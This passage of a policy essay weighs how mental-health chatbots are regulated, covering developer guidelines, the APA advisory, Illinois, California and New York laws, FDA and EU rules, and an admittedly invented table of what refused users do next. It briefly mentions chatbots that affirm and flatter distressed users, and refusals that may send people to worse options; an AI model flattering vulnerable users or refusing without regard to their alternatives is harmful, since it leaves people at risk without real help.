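The large developers have published broad aims for their models. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT in October 2025, it wrote that its models should support users' relationships with other people, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be related to distress, and watch more closely for indirect signs of suicide risk. Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that Claude should respond with compassion to people with suicidal thoughts and point them towards helplines, professionals, or trusted friends and family. Google's guidelines for the Gemini app forbid instructions for suicide and other self-harm, including eating disorders.

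These aims are sensible, but they don't show users how often the models achieve them or how many false alarms the company accepts. Outsiders could find out if companies gave them access. Researchers from MIT asked the US regulator to require this for independent testers, who could then simulate crises and check the replies. The testers could use VERA-MH, an open-source test of chatbots' responses to suicide risk described in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*. Licensed clinicians agreed with one another fairly well on this test, and an AI judge agreed with the clinicians about as well.

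### Asking patients about chatbots

Clinicians can reduce harm to the patients they see without waiting for developers. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) recommends that clinicians routinely ask patients about chatbots, discuss what the tools can and can't do, and keep reviewing any guidance patients get from the tools. Patients should tell their clinicians which chatbots they use.

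Many patients could already tell their clinicians about using AI. According to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*, 77% of more than 1,200 American psychologists surveyed said their patients were using AI. Some patients use it to diagnose themselves, and others to help with self-discipline.

How a clinician asks about chatbot use will affect the answer, because a patient who expects a lecture will probably not mention it. Shaddy Saba of New York University, who co-wrote a 2026 paper urging therapists to have these conversations, compares them to asking about drugs or alcohol, according to InsideHook's *Therapists Should Ask Patients About Their AI Use, New Paper Advises*. He wants therapists to ask without judgment, which is harm reduction in its original sense.

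The answer can also reveal things the patient has told nobody else. Thomas Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, explains in KSJD's *A new paper says mental health therapists should talk to patients* (2026) that people often discuss with chatbots what they fear others would judge, such as thoughts of suicide. In Michigan Public's *How are you using AI?* (2026), Insel also calls a chatbot that affirms and flatters "the opposite of therapy", but it may still be the only place where a patient has mentioned wanting to die.

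Clinicians need to ask how patients use AI, as well as whether they use it. According to guidance from the Anxiety and Depression Association of America, many clinicians were curious but didn't ask how much their patients used it or in what pattern. Using a chatbot for ten minutes a week to plan a difficult phone call is very different from using one for three hours every night. It would also help to ask what the patient would have done without the chatbot, because the answer might be to sleep, ring a friend or drink.

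The advisory asks clinicians to watch for risks that depend on the patient's condition. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder might ask forty times whether he could have left the gas on. A friend would lose patience, but a chatbot will reassure him every time, which may strengthen the compulsion. He and his therapist could agree that he won't use it for reassurance. According to the advisory, a chatbot may help patients with social anxiety practise introductions, provided they then try them on people. The association followed up in June 2026 with a guide for patients, which epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026) summarises. The guide advises patients to verify what AI tells them and to limit their use so that it doesn't crowd out sleep, work or company.

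The advisory is less useful for people who have no clinician. It recommends against relying on chatbots for treatment but accepts them as a supplement to an ongoing relationship with a professional. That is good advice for a patient with a therapist, and the insured student who could book an appointment should consider it seriously. But a woman in a district with no clinic has no such relationship. The association lists shortages, cost and stigma among the reasons people use chatbots, and it calls for more investment in human care, but it has less to offer her in the meantime. She would get more from a list of products that handle crises well, and from a village health worker or schoolteacher who knew to ask the same questions as a psychologist.

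The association also proposes limiting chatbots' memory so that users are less likely to feel they are in a continuing relationship. This may reduce dependence, but it would also prevent a chatbot from detecting that someone has been sleeping less and sounding more hopeless for three weeks. That loss could outweigh the benefit for people who have nobody else to notice such changes.

### Illinois and other American states

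In August 2025 Illinois enacted Public Act 104-0054, the first state law to explicitly define and regulate AI in psychotherapy, according to Szoke, Pridgen and Held (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Services Under Illinois Public Act 104‐0054*. They sort its effects on therapists roughly as follows:

| Status | Uses of AI |
|---|---|
| Allowed | Scheduling, billing, keeping records, finding referrals; also drafting notes from recorded sessions, if the patient gives written consent and the therapist reviews them |
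| Banned, even with consent | Therapeutic conversation with patients, independent treatment decisions, detecting emotions or mental states |
| Unclear | Summaries of sessions for patients, mood check-ins, intake tools, software that alerts the therapist to signs of suicide risk |

The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The law has no process for companies to show that their chatbots are safe and effective, so the ban would apply even to a tool with excellent trial results. The law also has no explicit exemption for research, which may discourage trials that could settle whether these tools are safe and effective.

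The law protects some people. A patient who pays for therapy has good reason to object if the clinic quietly replaces half of it with a chatbot, and her realistic alternative is a therapist. The law does much less for someone who has no therapist. Its ban covers therapeutic communication "in a clinical or professional setting", so it probably doesn't apply to a person who talks about his troubles with ChatGPT at home. The law is therefore strictest about uses that a clinician could supervise. A clinic with a three-month waiting list can't offer the people on it a purpose-built chatbot supervised by its own staff, but they can all open a general-purpose one right away.

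Szoke and colleagues propose a standard of evidence instead of a permanent ban. They would require at least two randomised trials, or equally strong studies of individual patients, showing that a tool is at least as good as an established treatment and does no harm. Developers would also have to show that the tool works as designed at least 80% of the time, and state which patients they tested it on. This standard would suit a clinic choosing between treatments, but requiring a tool to be at least as good as an established treatment is too strict for people whose alternative is a waiting list. The 80% threshold is also much too low for recognising a suicidal crisis.

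California and New York have passed laws that are closer to harm reduction. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires companies that offer AI companions to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a human. California's, in force since January 2026, also requires a protocol for suicide and self-harm, and requires companies to remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. Neither law stops people who have no other support from using a chatbot. But a company can have a protocol that works badly, and reminders are easy to dismiss.

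### The FDA and over-the-counter therapy

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates products intended to diagnose or treat illness. As of November 2026, it had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). Two companies have advertised that the FDA granted their chatbots a designation for faster review, but such a designation doesn't guarantee authorisation.

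Most products avoid the question of FDA review by claiming to support "wellness" instead of treating depression. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* points out that people regularly use language models as mental health tools, which makes a test based on the seller's intention hard to apply. A company's wording affects what the FDA will review, but it doesn't stop suicidal people from using the product.

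The FDA's advisers discussed treatment chatbots in November 2025. The *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that the agency had by then authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none that used generative AI for mental health. The agency asked the committee to consider a chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who weren't in therapy. Members thought this could shorten waits and reach more people. They wanted trials that used a better comparison than a waiting list, excluded few patients, and counted how often the chatbot missed signs of danger.

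Members considered a chatbot available over the counter much riskier than a prescribed one. For people with an existing diagnosis, they would consider it only in mild cases, and only with evidence as strong as they would require for supervised use. They saw still more risk in a chatbot that diagnosed people itself, because it would have to rule out other illnesses and detect suicidal intent, and they judged that AI couldn't yet do this reliably. For children and adolescents, they wanted large trials and continuous oversight by clinicians even for a prescribed chatbot. They also worried that poor communities would get chatbots in place of the human care available to everyone else.

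These concerns are reasonable, but acting on all of them would direct the best-tested chatbots to people who can already see a doctor. Someone who can't get an appointment can't get a prescription either, and will probably keep using whatever is free. At the same meeting, Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute reported that digital tools show the greatest benefit for people who aren't getting other care. Nicholas Jacobson, one of Therabot's developers, warned against a prescription-only approach. He has an interest in the outcome, but his warning is consistent with the evidence on who lacks care.

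The lightest approach has problems too. Thomas Hull, who works for the company that makes Ash, argued that wellness chatbots are low-risk and that existing rules are enough. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research replied that vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis, so the distinction between wellness and treatment doesn't hold. She is right about that. Ana may download a wellness app to sleep better in March and be thinking about suicide in May, while the app is still labeled "wellness".

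### Britain and the European Union

British and European rules also depend heavily on what the seller intends the software to do. In Britain, software made to treat depression can count as a medical device, in which case the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates it. The agency's guidance on digital mental health technology sets standards for safety and for reporting harm, though Olisaeloka and colleagues think these need adapting for chatbots that act without a clinician. The standards mostly don't apply to a general-purpose chatbot that makes no medical claim.

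In the European Union, a chatbot sold as a treatment may have to comply with both medical device rules and the AI Act. For high-risk systems, the Act requires risk management, human oversight, and standards of accuracy and transparency. It also bans AI that exploits people's age, disability or social or economic situation in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban could apply to a general-purpose chatbot that kept lonely teenagers talking, but a regulator would have to prove both exploitation and harm.

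Strict rules on medical chatbots usefully protect people who have access to good care, but for people who don't, the most valuable part is probably reporting requirements, because they can improve a product without removing it. Any rules will be hard to enforce. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* cites an analysis that found no verifiable evidence of European or American authorisation for 95% of the 95,731 apps on Google's store that probably qualified as medical software.

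### What a refused user does next

A rule that removes a chatbot helps people only if they move on to something better. Take Ana's expected PHQ-9 scores again, with 10 for the chatbot, 12 for no help, 9 for the workbook and 7 for a therapist, and suppose that a less suitable general-purpose chatbot would leave her at 11. If a regulator bans the first chatbot, 100 people like her might divide up in either of these ways:

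| What they do after the ban | If therapists are scarce | If therapists are easier to find |
|---|---|---|
| Use the general-purpose chatbot | 50 | 20 |
| Do nothing | 30 | 30 |
| Use the workbook | 10 | 10 |
| See a therapist | 10 | 40 |
| Average score | 10.7 | 9.5 |

The same ban makes people worse off on average where therapists are scarce and better off where they aren't. These numbers are invented and leave out rare harms, which could justify a ban even where therapists are scarce. But a regulator could estimate the real numbers by asking users what they would do without the product, and by surveying them again after a product closes. What users would do instead also matters when a chatbot refuses a single conversation. The refusal may save lives if most of the people it turns away call a crisis line, but it may lead to deaths if most of them try a companion app.

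Critics respond with a strong argument that people's alternatives aren't fixed. Users can't easily tell a good chatbot from a bad one, since both sound warm and confident. Trials and clinical reviewers cost money, so a company that skips them can charge less or spend more on advertising. If regulators allow any product that is better than nothing, weak products may drive out the good ones that would otherwise have become people's best alternative.

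Woebot closed its consumer app in 2025. Its founder blamed the cost of meeting the FDA's requirements and the arrival of language models that the agency hadn't worked out how to regulate. A relatively careful company left the market while general-purpose chatbots, which made no medical claims and so avoided those costs, kept growing. Weak regulation of some products and expensive regulation of others can together cause the crowding out that critics fear. Basic safety rules should therefore apply to any chatbot that many people use for their mental health, however it is marketed.

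Critics also argue that sellers should prove their products safe, instead of leaving the public to prove them dangerous. This seems right. The company has records of the conversations, earns the money and can pay for a trial, while a user can't detect a risk of one in 10,000 from her own experience. Sellers now carry little of the burden. Torous and Cipriani found that, as of August 2025, no chatbot's seller was willing to take medical or legal responsibility for treating people with a mental illness. FDA authorisation may not change that. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen warned the agency's advisers that companies might use it as a defence against people they had harmed.

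The evidence a company has to provide should depend on whether it offers support or advertises a treatment. Requiring two large trials before anyone may offer a supportive conversation would take chatbots away from people who have nothing else, possibly for years. Regulators could instead let a company stay on the market if it passes independent tests of how its chatbot handles suicidal and delusional users in the languages it supports, reports serious harms, and tells users whether anyone reads their messages. To advertise a treatment for depression, a company should also need randomised trials comparing its chatbot with other help people could get, because that claim draws patients away from a therapist or a workbook. A company that fails the basic tests should have to fix the product or withdraw it. If it withdraws the product, the regulator should require it to give users notice and refer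 them to something safer, since a sudden closure can hurt people who rely on the product, as Soulmate's did.
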